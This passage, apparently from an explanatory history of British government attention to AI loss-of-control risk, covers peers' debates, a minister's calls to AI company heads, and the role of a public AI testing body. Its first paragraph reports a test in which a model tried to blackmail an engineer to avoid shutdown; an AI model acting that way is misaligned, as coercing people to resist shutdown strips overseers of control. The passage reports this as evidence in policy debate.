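The House of Lords Library also gives recent advances in AI as the reason for the growing attention to loss of control. In January, peers cited evidence that no witness could have described in 2016, such as an experiment in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Bostrom had predicted such resistance in theory, but after 2025 ministers could also read about it in test results.

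Before his speech, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, who had presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at the White House's 2016 workshop, and to Demis Hassabis, who had met MPs at DeepMind that same year. He called them because they now ran two of the world's leading AI companies, so even these calls are little evidence that the earlier contacts had a lasting effect.

The early contacts probably mattered more for what the government could do once it became interested. The letter came from a public body that already had staff, access to models and three years of test results, and one of its senior figures had come from the Oxford programme. Without that body, Burnham would have relied much more on the companies to tell him how worried to be. But the public record doesn't rule out that a British government alarmed by ChatGPT would have founded a testing institute in 2023 even without the early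 contacts, hiring its experts from universities and AI laboratories.
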